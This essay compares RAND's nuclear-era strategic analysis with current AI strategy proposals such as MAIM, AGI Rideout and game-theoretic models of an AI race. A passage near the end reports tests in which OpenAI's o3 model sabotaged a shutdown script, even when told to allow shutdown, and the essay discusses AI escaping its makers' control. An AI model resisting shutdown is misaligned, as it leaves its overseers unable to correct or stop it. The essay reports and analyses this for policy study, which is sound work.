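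In *Responsibility in scholarship*, the nuclear policy historian Bernstein (2026) replies to Wilson by going through Wilson's documents. In 1960 the president's science advisers wrote that there "may be valid arguments" for an early missile defense, and Wilson dropped the "may". Wilson says Bethe recommended $335 million for missile defense that year, but Bernstein thinks the letter Wilson cites is ambiguous and may endorse a cut of $63 million. Bernstein also says there seems to be no evidence that Garwin, who worked for IBM, consulted for any outside defense contractor after about 1952. His strongest evidence is a letter Garwin sent to every US senator in July 1969, which attacked the planned system and said that Garwin had contributed to the concepts behind it. Garwin is unlikely to have told the senators this if he was hiding his weapons work.

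Bernstein seriously weakens the charge of deceit but does less damage to the claim about research. He cites an advisory panel's report of October 1965, which warned early on that deploying missile defenses might leave the United States worse off in the long run, and complains that Wilson left this out. But the panel also recommended continuing design work and research, which is almost exactly development without deployment. Bernstein suggests that its members were giving the system's supporters a small part of what they wanted. That is plausible, but like Wilson's reading, it is a guess about motives. Nobody can settle the matter soon, because the government has closed Bethe's papers to researchers on national-security grounds.

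Bernstein was answering the article, and the book's wider argument doesn't depend on whether two physicists were candid, because advisers can be honest and still assume that the laboratories will stay open. Wilson says that some served these forces "without realizing they were doing it".

The charge needs some adjustment for RAND. The Air Force paid RAND's analysts openly, but they depended on it more completely than a professor with a consulting contract depended on a patron, as Barlow found when he asked to work on something else. Li writes that almost all of RAND's strategists regarded nuclear weapons as a permanent military necessity. Kaufmann thought disarmament extremely hard to enforce but wanted negotiations to continue. Wohlstetter and his colleagues did not need to hide an interest in weapons research, because their reports openly recommended weapons. The Air Force's money probably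 did affect the range of questions the analysts asked. They almost always started from the assumption that the United States would keep a nuclear force.

### What officials found easy to accept

Officials took up these ideas most readily when they could act alone, spend little and keep their forces. The fail-safe procedure, the use of overseas bases for refueling and Kennedy's locks met all three conditions. The Joint Chiefs disliked the locks but lost no weapons, and the president could order them without asking Moscow. The hotline needed Soviet agreement, but it cost almost nothing and left both arsenals unchanged.

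Ideas that failed one of the conditions were usually not adopted. SAC thought the bomber shelters cost too much. The United States had already promised its allies missiles in Europe, and it deployed them despite warnings that they were exposed. Limits on multiple warheads required a treaty and would have denied both the Air Force and the Navy something they wanted.

This pattern comes from a handful of cases, and historians know less about proposals that were never adopted because those left fewer records. The conditions also don't depend on whether an idea makes war less likely. The services eagerly bought better missile guidance, for example, which needed nobody's consent and took nothing from them.

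The ABM Treaty does not fit this pattern, because it needed Soviet consent and years of negotiation, and it stopped the Army from building a nationwide defense it had worked toward since the 1950s. The analysts had a strong case against such a defense, but Nixon gave up the defense only when Congress might have refused to fund it anyway and the Soviet Union was ready to accept the same limit.

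## What defense analysts now propose for advanced AI

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States and China leave their largest AI data centers open to each other's sabotage, so that neither could expect to get away with a bid for dominance. They modeled the proposal on the ABM Treaty, which had left the United States and the Soviet Union open to each other's retaliation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. None of them worked for RAND, but RAND analysts replied the same month and later offered alternatives.

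### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his coauthors worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual work. A country that had it alone could speed up all its military research. It might learn to find submarines in the deep ocean or to shoot down every incoming missile, and its rivals would then lose their second-strike capability. The quickest route to superintelligence would be what they call an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of copies of an AI system design the next generation without human researchers. Even if this made research only ten times faster, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year. They think a government that began a recursion at full speed would probably lose control of it, because today's safeguards are unreliable and nobody can safely rehearse the later stages.

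A rival would have a reason to stop such a project whatever outcome it expected. If the project succeeded, the rival would be at its owner's mercy, and if the owner lost control, everyone would be in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that governments will sabotage each other's most threatening projects, and will hesitate to start their own because they expect the same. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They think the United States and China are already in this position.

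The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would first read the developers' messages to learn what they were building. Hackers or insiders would then corrupt the training data or make the chips fail more often, and the developers might blame bad luck, since training is hard to predict even without interference. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then physical attacks on the data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

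Defense analysts borrow from the ABM Treaty the idea of agreeing to stay vulnerable. Governments would promise not to bury or fortify their large data centers. Fortification would be a poor investment anyway, because an underground center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, cost several hundred billion dollars, and still be open to sabotage during construction. But even a rumor of such a project might frighten a rival into acting early.

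Other measures are meant to keep a dispute from spreading. Governments would put data centers far from cities, as they did with missile silos, and would tell each other in advance how they might respond to a dangerous project. Inspectors would check whether a data center was running ordinary consumer services or building something more threatening. A human inspector might learn commercial or military secrets, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an AI inspector that would examine the code and report only whether the project followed the rules. They see the standoff as a way to gain time for better verification, and do not want it to last for decades.

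MAIM is mainly a restraint idea, because each country would refrain from pursuing superintelligence alone, and from building fortifications to protect such an effort, as long as the other did the same. Fear of sabotage would hold them to it, at least at first. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and nobody could verify that they had stopped. They also reject a government crash program to reach superintelligence first, because China could see the site by satellite and would not wait to be dominated.

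The rest of their strategy is more about advantage. They want the United States to make its own advanced chips and drones, bring AI into its weapons, and help keep the Western world at the forefront. A government could build the chip factories and drones without agreeing to an inspection. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article promoting the plan, describes MAIM itself as "designed to maintain strategic advantage".

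### Whether the threat would work

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr questioned whether threats of this kind would deter anyone or make the world safer. Mazarr restates their main objections in a 2026 essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. One is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to the plan's physical attacks but a weaker one to hacking, which needs no missiles. Even after a successful hack, though, a developer can often restart the failed training run.

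The RAND analysts also saw no obvious threshold for attacking, and doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. Suppose, for example, that there is a 5 percent chance that the rival is making a real bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies detect nine out of ten such bids but mistake an ordinary project for a bid one time in five. If they raise an alarm, there is only about a 19 percent chance that the bid is real.

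A government might still act on that alarm. If it rates the harm from attacking at 15 and the harm from being dominated at 100, then by Schelling's reasoning about surprise attack it should strike whenever the probability of being dominated exceeds 15 percent. An alarm that is wrong four times in five would meet that threshold, and the government would attack a nuclear-armed country because of it. The RAND analysts warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's laboratories with near paranoia.

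They had another reason to doubt that the threat would deter. A country loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or the rival sabotages it, so it may as well keep going. Suppose a government values a successful bid at 100 and expects the rival to wreck nine attempts in ten. Trying is worth 10 on average, before expenses, and stopping is worth nothing. To make trying unattractive, the rival has to inflict some further loss. If sabotage also did other damage that the government valued at 12, the expected loss would be 10.8, which is more than the expected gain. A destroyed data center might be loss enough, but a spoiled training run probably would not, so the mildest forms of sabotage are the weakest deterrents.

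Other critics focused on what the two sides could see. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that governments would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM assumes. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the plan with the usual conditions for deterrence, such as a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and finds that it falls short in its present form.

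Mazarr's broadest objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. He thinks the Cold War never became a direct war because each side had a second-strike capability. Under MAIM, both sides stay vulnerable and prepare to strike first. But they would still have nuclear weapons, so a president who bombed Chinese data centers would have to expect retaliation, perhaps against American cities. This makes the threat of bombing them hard to believe unless superintelligence is about to make retaliation impossible.

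Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, whatever strategy governments adopt. Spies already have orders to study rival AI projects, and military hackers are preparing to attack them. MAIM would make this somewhat more orderly by having governments explain what alarms them and how they would respond.

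They named an intelligence recursion as the activity that should provoke sabotage. David Abecassis, a critic, had argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections put it at months or years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if necessary. They also argued that red lines need not be exact. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the power grid.

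They thought the threat would still do some good against a government that refused to be deterred. That government would have to spend money on protecting its project instead of on research. Fortifying the project and refusing to negotiate would also reveal its intentions.

Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) are right that governments would spy on each other and consider sabotage even if nobody had thought of MAIM. Their best argument is that a threat can lead to an agreement, because a government has little reason to let inspectors into a data center unless it fears what will happen if it refuses.

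MAIM's supporters are less persuasive on Mazarr's point about retaliation, most of which they accept. They say MAIM is preemption, more like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program than like nuclear deterrence. But China, unlike Iran, has many nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If secure retaliation does not keep MAIM stable, its supporters need another reason to expect a frightened government to wait for better evidence, and a ladder of agreed warnings is a weak one.

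### Pledges and protection

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, rests on a different forecast. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to be much better at some tasks than others. Many of its benefits would take years to appear, because scientists would have to check its discoveries and factories would have to make the resulting products. No country would then gain control over the rest in a single moment. He expects a growing series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, or an AI system doing harm that nobody intended. Bombing the other side's data centers would not help much with any of these.

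Mazarr's strategy has four parts. First, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate against dangers that both fear. Second, the United States would gather as much intelligence as it could on foreign AI programs and on accidents and misuse. Third, it would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Fourth, and most important to Mazarr, it would make itself hard to hurt by hiding, dispersing and fortifying its data centers, protecting power and communications, and preparing the public to cope when systems fail. The country should also keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

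Mazarr's proposal is mostly about stability. Its promises and protection would make an attack less tempting without requiring the United States to build less capable AI. He does ask the country to use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that others do not fear being subjugated. But the third part of his proposal would have the United States continue developing advanced AI, and he says the country must not give up a significant lead to anyone else.

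A promise not to sabotage is hard to verify, and Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough. The proposed intelligence-gathering could make the promise harder to believe, because espionage is also the first step in MAIM's ladder of sabotage. A Chinese official who found American spyware in a laboratory could not tell whether it was there to reassure Washington or to prepare an attack.

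Mazarr and Hendrycks disagree most sharply about protecting data centers. Mazarr wants to shelter and disperse them, as RAND once proposed for bombers. But a data center that survives an attack can keep developing whatever the rival feared. If the rival thinks superintelligence will arrive suddenly and be decisive, it may attack before the fortifications are finished, and a large underground center could take years to build. If progress is gradual, each data center matters less, and protecting all of them reduces the benefit of attacking any one.

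Mazarr's case for gradual progress is convincing for drugs and aircraft, which people have to test and manufacture, but weaker for cyberweapons, which an AI system can write, test and use from inside a data center. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that most of the leading AI companies plan to automate their own research, so it would be risky for a government to assume they will fail. Mazarr also acknowledges that beliefs matter as much as facts. He thinks neither government now expects a sudden, decisive loss, and that reports of official Chinese thinking describe a long contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. If those views changed, the pressure to attack could return even if he is right about the technology.

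### Riding out the transition

Mueller, one of the three analysts who had answered MAIM, worked with David Frelinger on a related strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argued that the danger comes from a widespread expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They drew on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War, and proposed that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however events unfold, and to leave American leaders with as many choices as possible afterward, rather than to win the race or slow it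 down.

Mueller had laid out the options in a September 2025 collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), which RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a global affairs center at the University of Pennsylvania. He wrote that a government can avert an attack on an AI project by protecting the project so that the attack would fail, threatening to punish the attacker, or offering the rival something, such as information or shared technology, that makes peace more attractive. Cyberattacks and sabotage are difficult to punish because the victim may not know who was responsible. Protection works against an unknown attacker too, which helps explain why the Rideout strategy relies on it.

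According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned critique on a blog, Frelinger and Mueller would create an agency to develop responses to new AI threats and an intelligence center to watch for them. They describe the strategy as relatively cheap, but the critique casts doubt on this because spare equipment, dispersed facilities and hardened buildings all cost money and take engineers away from other work. RAND's 1956 bomber program also looked cheap, but SAC declined to build the shelters.

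The critique's more serious objection is that AI might improve itself so quickly that a country would be helpless afterward even if the strategy had brought it and its data centers through the transition intact. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection as Mueller, gives one reason to doubt this. He argues that even a country with AGI could not count on destroying a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or stopping them in flight. It could never test such an operation under real conditions, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. He worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

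If Fearon is right, a country with submarines at sea can remain secure even if a rival develops advanced AI first. Much of his argument depends on the attacker's uncertainty rather than on the defender being cleverer, and even a very capable attacker would find that uncertainty hard to remove. But Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its submarines were about to become detectable might attack for fear of losing them.

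AGI Rideout is the proposal most clearly aimed at stability, because it is meant to make attack less tempting however fast AI develops. The countermeasures are harder to classify, because a way to stop an adversary's AI-guided drones would mostly help a defender, but a way to stop its nuclear missiles would have the same drawback as the missile defenses of the 1960s, which would have worked best for a country that struck first.

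Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), also at RAND, argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that people can enjoy the benefits of AI only if they also keep meaningful control over their own lives. They treat stability among competing powers as a means to this end, since people will need enough of it to work out how to have both.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

None of these RAND strategies involves the United States slowing down. Other RAND analysts have used game theory to study when two rivals would choose to slow down. RAND mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the best-known model of this problem, the prisoner's dilemma, in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both keep silent than if both betray.

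In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modeled a race between two countries, such as the United States and China. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. The model assumes that one of them will develop AGI. The country that develops it first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* to account for the added risk of catastrophe.

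When the other country keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) but also brings a loss of *c*. The outcome depends on which is larger. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table uses these invented values to show what the United States can expect at two levels of catastrophic risk.

| American pace | Chinese pace | US payoff if *c* is 10 | US payoff if *c* is 20 |
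|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 66 | 56 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 34 | 24 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 40 |

If the cost is 10, the United States does better by accelerating, whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both accelerate and each ends up with 50 when each could have had 60. If the cost is 20, the United States should keep to the baseline as long as China does, but accelerate if China accelerates. Restraint is then possible if each government is confident that the other will also hold back. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two countries need a shared understanding of the danger and a way to verify each other's actions.

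They assume that both governments consider the danger equally serious. If China rated the danger at 10 and the United States rated it at 20, China would accelerate whatever the United States did, and the United States would do better to accelerate too, despite being more worried.

The model may exaggerate the pressure to race because it assumes that one country's haste causes all the added risk. Two hurried projects would probably be more dangerous than one. In the model, once China has accelerated, the United States faces the full added risk whether or not it joins in, so it loses nothing by racing too. If a second racer added another 20 to the expected harm, the United States would do better to hold back even if China raced. Abraham and colleagues say later work could change the assumption about risk.

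They also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Until then, both gain something from ordinary AI progress. If one breaks an agreement to hold back, both accelerate from then on. Suppose *c* is 10 and, in each round without AGI, a country gains 2 if both hold back, 1 if both accelerate, and 3 if it accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 78 and breaking it about 62. If the chance is 90 percent, keeping it is worth about 60 and breaking it about 65. An agreement might therefore hold for years and then collapse when AGI seemed close, which is when people would most want it to hold.

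Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found less room for cooperation. In his one-round game between the United States and China, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, where neither country can do better by changing its own policy alone. Root then added "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes, each of which made the rivalry less stable. Cooperation to stop the technology from spreading became possible only when he included dangers that accumulate and threaten everyone, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intended.

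Root's result supports the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that governments will drift toward sabotage. It does not support their hope that the threat of sabotage will be enough, because the two governments in his game do sabotage each other and both end up worse off. His study also differs from the earlier one on repeated play, which can sustain restraint in one model but makes matters worse in the other. Both models are useful for seeing what restraint would depend on, but the analysts chose the payoffs themselves, so neither is a forecast of what Washington or Beijing will do.

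### Why arms control fits AI badly

Abraham and colleagues make restraint depend on verification, and several of the papers for RAND and Perry World House suggest that limits on AI would be very hard to verify. In one of them, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. A satellite can count missile silos without exposing much else, because silos have no civilian use and stand apart from the rest of the economy. Military and civilian AI, however, are often the same. A model that schedules deliveries for a retailer might schedule ammunition shipments for an army, on the same chips in the same building. An inspector would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets to find out which it was doing.

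The 1972 limits on launchers did not cover warheads, and a limit on data centers would also leave a gap, because better software can get more out of the same chips. The AI inspector that Hendrycks and colleagues propose might narrow the gap by checking software without revealing its secrets, but each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspector.

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI recognizable rather than limiting how much AI a country has. A group of leading states and companies, which they call an AI cartel, would set common standards for military systems. The systems might carry watermarks that others could check, run on distinct hardware or follow particular safety rules. Companies could gain by joining because governments might pay more for approved products, help cover the cost of meeting the standards and shut other firms out of valuable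 markets.

The cartel is best seen as a way to improve stability that could later lead to restraint. It would not limit capabilities at first, but a government that could identify a rival's military AI would have less to guess about, and the two could later agree to limit such systems. Members would also gain an advantage over everyone outside the cartel. The companies' motives for taking part are more believable than those of the armed forces, which would gain little by marking their most useful systems for an enemy to find.

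Other contributors to the collection disagreed about whether a slower race would be safer. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, when governments have to guess at each other's progress, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed is the problem, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. He forecast that by 2027 AI would be able to do most economically valuable work done on a computer, and would make cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier to produce. Kreps's argument requires the racers to be open with each other, but a government that believes the winner will dominate has a strong reason to hide its work, so Brundage's is the safer assumption. Kreps still identifies a real drawback of delay, since an agreement that slowed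 development without making it more visible would prolong the uncertainty.

### Work on staying ahead

RAND has also published studies that treat AI mainly as a source of national strength. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for telling when an early lead in AGI would fade and when it would reinforce itself until one country dominated the world economy. A government could use this framework to decide how much to fear a rival's lead or how hard to pursue its own.

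RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that American officials are wrongly preparing for a sprint to AGI that somebody will win within a few years. It says a marathon is the better comparison, with the United States competing with China by spreading AI through its economy and institutions. The proposal is meant to give the United States an advantage, but it could have a calming effect if it persuaded officials that reaching AGI a few months late would not be a disaster.

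Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, measures success by AI's benefits minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. By this measure, a country that gained 100 from AI and lost 40 to accidents would be behind one that gained 80 and lost 10. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complicated systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Jackson therefore presents resilience and risk management as ways to beat competitors, while Mazarr presents resilience as a way to keep the peace. Backup power for a hospital or better security for a data center might serve either purpose.

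Work on military AI also mixes the two purposes. RAND Europe (2024) developed a framework for judging the technology's risks and opportunities for a country such as the United Kingdom. It covers how AI might strengthen logistics, training and firepower, as well as its effects on deterrence, crises and efforts to end a conflict. An official could use it to look for an advantage over an adversary or to identify where seeking one might start a war.

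How officials use such studies may depend on whether they believe that being first to develop AGI is decisive. RAND has run hundreds of exercises testing reactions to AGI, for policymakers, industry leaders and others, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. In one series, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players had to advise the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought that AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

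## Whether the nuclear record predicts what analysts will do with AI

RAND's exercises put analysts in the same room as the officials who would have to respond to AGI. RAND's published strategies, Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium among them, mostly advise those officials to protect what the country has and to avoid falling far behind. The history of nuclear weapons gives a reason to expect such advice:

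1. Defense analysts bring into government mainly the ideas that their sponsors can use.
2. Sponsors can use stability and advantage ideas more easily than limits on what they may have.
3. The people who sponsor work on AI resemble the Air Force and the Pentagon in this respect.
4. Defense analysts will therefore bring into government mostly stability and advantage ideas about AI.

The conclusion concerns ideas that officials act on, which are a small part of what analysts write. RAND has given restraint some publicity in its newsletter. *Reducing AI Risks* (2025) suggested that AGI could raise the risk of conflict but also give the United States and China reasons to cooperate. Another issue, *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), introduced the race through the prisoner's dilemma. Hardly anyone outside the Air Force could read the bomber study, whereas anyone can read these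 newsletters, but no official has to act on them.

### Who has to want the idea

The bomber study fits the claim that analysts introduce ideas their sponsors can use. Other cases fit less well. The Air Force had not asked for Schelling's paper on mutual fear, and McNamara used figures from Kent, an Air Force general, to argue against nationwide defenses. An idea could advance despite a reluctant sponsor if another powerful official wanted it. Predicting what analysts will do with AI therefore requires knowing who holds power and what they want, as well as who pays the analysts.

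McNamara wanted a reason to buy fewer missiles because they came out of his budget. Officials in Washington don't have that budget motive to slow AI, since companies pay for most of the research and data centers. The Trump administration has also committed to developing AI quickly. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) recall in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In September 2026 Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

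The ABM Treaty is the one large exception to the claim that limits are harder to use than other ideas. Nixon accepted it after public opposition had made missile defense hard to fund. Voters could put similar pressure on AI companies. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI. If the movement grew large enough to worry a president, someone would have to work out the terms of an agreement, and defense analysts would be an obvious choice.

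### Who pays for RAND's work on AI

In 1960 RAND's president told Barlow that he could stop working on Air Force problems but that there would be no money to pay him. An analyst in the same position today would have more choices. The table shows RAND's revenue for fiscal year 2025, excluding subcontracts and research that RAND starts itself, from its *How We're Funded*.

| Source | Revenue in millions of dollars | Share |
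|---|---|---|
| Gifts and foundation grants | 91.4 | 19% |
| Office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies | 82.1 | 17% |
| Health and Human Services and related agencies | 72.6 | 15% |
| Homeland Security | 58.3 | 12% |
| Air Force | 55.7 | 12% |
| Army | 47.1 | 10% |
| Private companies | 2.9 | 1% |
| All others | 59.6 | 13% |

The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The Air Force, the Army and the other national security agencies together supplied about 39 percent of RAND's revenue and remain its largest group of customers, but RAND could survive losing any one of them.

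These figures cover all of RAND's work, including its research on health and education. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI chooses its own projects and pays for them from RAND's operating income and gifts. RAND states that donors do not influence the findings.

The best-documented donor is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In October 2023 it gave RAND $10.5 million to spend at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who divided the money among a technology policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a new center for the study of China, and a research fund for emerging technology and security. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* also lists gifts of $6 million, $5 million and $2.5 million, all from 2024. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records an earlier gift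 of $5.5 million in April 2023, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records a later one of $2.5 million in May 2025. The six gifts total $32 million, which is around 3 percent of RAND's revenue over the two years in which they arrived, but a much larger share of what RAND could spend on AI without a government client.

RAND's list of donors for fiscal year 2025 also includes Longview, a philanthropic adviser, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on catastrophic risks. Each gave at least $100,000, but the list does not show what the money was for.

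A larger sum came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors based at the conference organization TED. It raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of RAND and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR's own work, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR studies whether AI systems can act on their own, while RAND mostly studies how people might misuse them. According to RAND's *Canary*, the partners want to understand such risks before companies release new systems.

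Donors who worry about catastrophe have made it easier for RAND to study limits on AI, which weakens the comparison with the Air Force. Open Philanthropy classed its gifts as work on "potential risks from advanced AI". Yet Matheny spent much of the October 2023 gift on training and on China research, which could serve a plan for either restraint or winning. Donors also cannot put a proposal into effect. RAND has the money to recommend a slowdown without an armed service's approval, but its main AGI strategies do not recommend one.

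Matias is more skeptical of everyone's funding, arguing that any dispute among experts over AI is partly a dispute about who will get money and influence. He includes his own calls for independent testing in this. On this view, philanthropy still leaves analysts exposed to sponsors' interests, though different ones, and some of these sponsors would like to hear that AI is very dangerous.

### Companies build the systems

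A limit on missiles would have taken weapons from the Air Force, RAND's sponsor. The most advanced AI belongs to companies, and the government sometimes has to ask them for access. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). A president could limit what these companies build without taking anything from the armed forces. This should make restraint easier to accept than it was in the 1960s, at least until the armed forces come to depend on the same models.

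Private ownership also lets companies restrain themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company was slowing down too. According to ABC News, Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. The contractors that built the Minuteman could not have chosen to slow the nuclear arms race, because the government set the number of missiles.

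Analysts matter less if company heads can slow AI themselves and explain their reasons directly to the president. The two chief executives briefed the United Nations Security Council that month, and Altman went to the White House dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. RAND's analysts were valuable partly because generals had nobody else to explain how the hydrogen bomb changed strategy. AI companies employ their own experts, and the companies' models now do some of the analysts' work. Claude 4.7, an Anthropic model, drafted most of the account of the state of AI in Dodge and Hochberg's paper, and the two then edited the draft.

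Private ownership therefore makes limits more likely than the nuclear record suggests, but it makes defense analysts less likely to be the ones who bring them about.

### Dangers from one's own system

Except in an accident, an American missile mainly endangered the Soviet Union, so the case for giving it up usually depended on the Soviet Union giving up something too. But an AI system that escaped its makers' control could harm the country that built it, so a government might gain by holding back even if its rival did not.

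Suppose hurrying gives a country 16 units of advantage, and losing control of its own system would do it 1,000 units of harm. Hurrying is then a bad bet if it raises the chance of losing control by more than 1.6 percentage points. The rival's pace matters here only if it changes the size of the advantage or the added risk.

Nobody can measure the added risk to within a percentage point. ABC News quotes a safety researcher at Anthropic who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10 percent, and reports that analysts disagree about the likelihood. An official could choose a low estimate to justify continuing or a high one to justify stopping. Nuclear strategists could choose their numbers in the same way when they guessed how many surviving missiles would deter Moscow.

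The nearest nuclear precedent is the locks Kennedy ordered for nuclear weapons, which needed no Soviet consent and took no weapons away from the armed services. Tests and secure computing facilities for AI have the same appeal, since a company can adopt them and keep building. They limit AI development only if a bad test result stops a release or a training run. The danger of losing control of AI thus gives analysts a better argument for restraint than they had in the 1960s, but officials can respond to that danger with these easier measures instead.

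Dodge and Hochberg describe the danger that people could lose control of an AI system, but their advice doesn't address it. They cite tests from May 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. They conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is extremely important, but they also want the United States to go "as quickly as possible". If nobody can control a dangerous system, keeping it from China does not protect Americans from it.

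### Nothing quite like a second strike

RAND's most successful nuclear idea gave the Air Force something to buy that could make both countries safer. It also gave McNamara a limit on how much to buy, because the number of warheads that had to survive did not depend on the size of the Soviet force.

Analysts have suggested several things that might play the same part for AI. Fearon would rely on existing nuclear forces, Mazarr on data centers and power supplies that can survive an attack, and Hendrycks and colleagues on the ability to sabotage a rival's project. Nuclear forces come closest, because a country with submarines at sea can punish an attack however advanced the attacker's software is. But they are a poor answer to a rival that becomes much richer or takes over foreign markets, because a threat to destroy its cities over that would be hard to believe.

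A protected data center preserves the ability to keep competing, and no number of data centers is enough if the rival can keep adding more. An official who asks how much AI the country needs is therefore likely to hear "more than China has". The lack of a stopping point pushes analysts toward ideas about gaining an advantage.

It also weakens part of the prediction. Stability ideas did well in the nuclear age because survivable weapons were available and the military services wanted to own them. If AI offers fewer purchases that reassure both sides, analysts will have fewer such ideas to promote, and they will face a starker choice between advantage and restraint than Wohlstetter did.

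### The case against AI arms control, and the case for it

Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia research group, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that arms control works by counting and capping things, and that AI offers nothing suitable to count. The same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. AI depends on computing time, the numerical settings that make up a trained model, skilled engineers and electricity, and they think none of these can be inspected or capped.

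In their view, even a limit that looked fair would hurt the United States more than China. American courts and officials would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese developers could ignore it. China is also behind in the best models and the chips to run them, so it would gain from anything that slowed everyone else. Suppose the United States has 500 units of computing power and China has 100, and both accept a ceiling of 100. If China hides another 20, the United States goes from having five times as much as China to having less.

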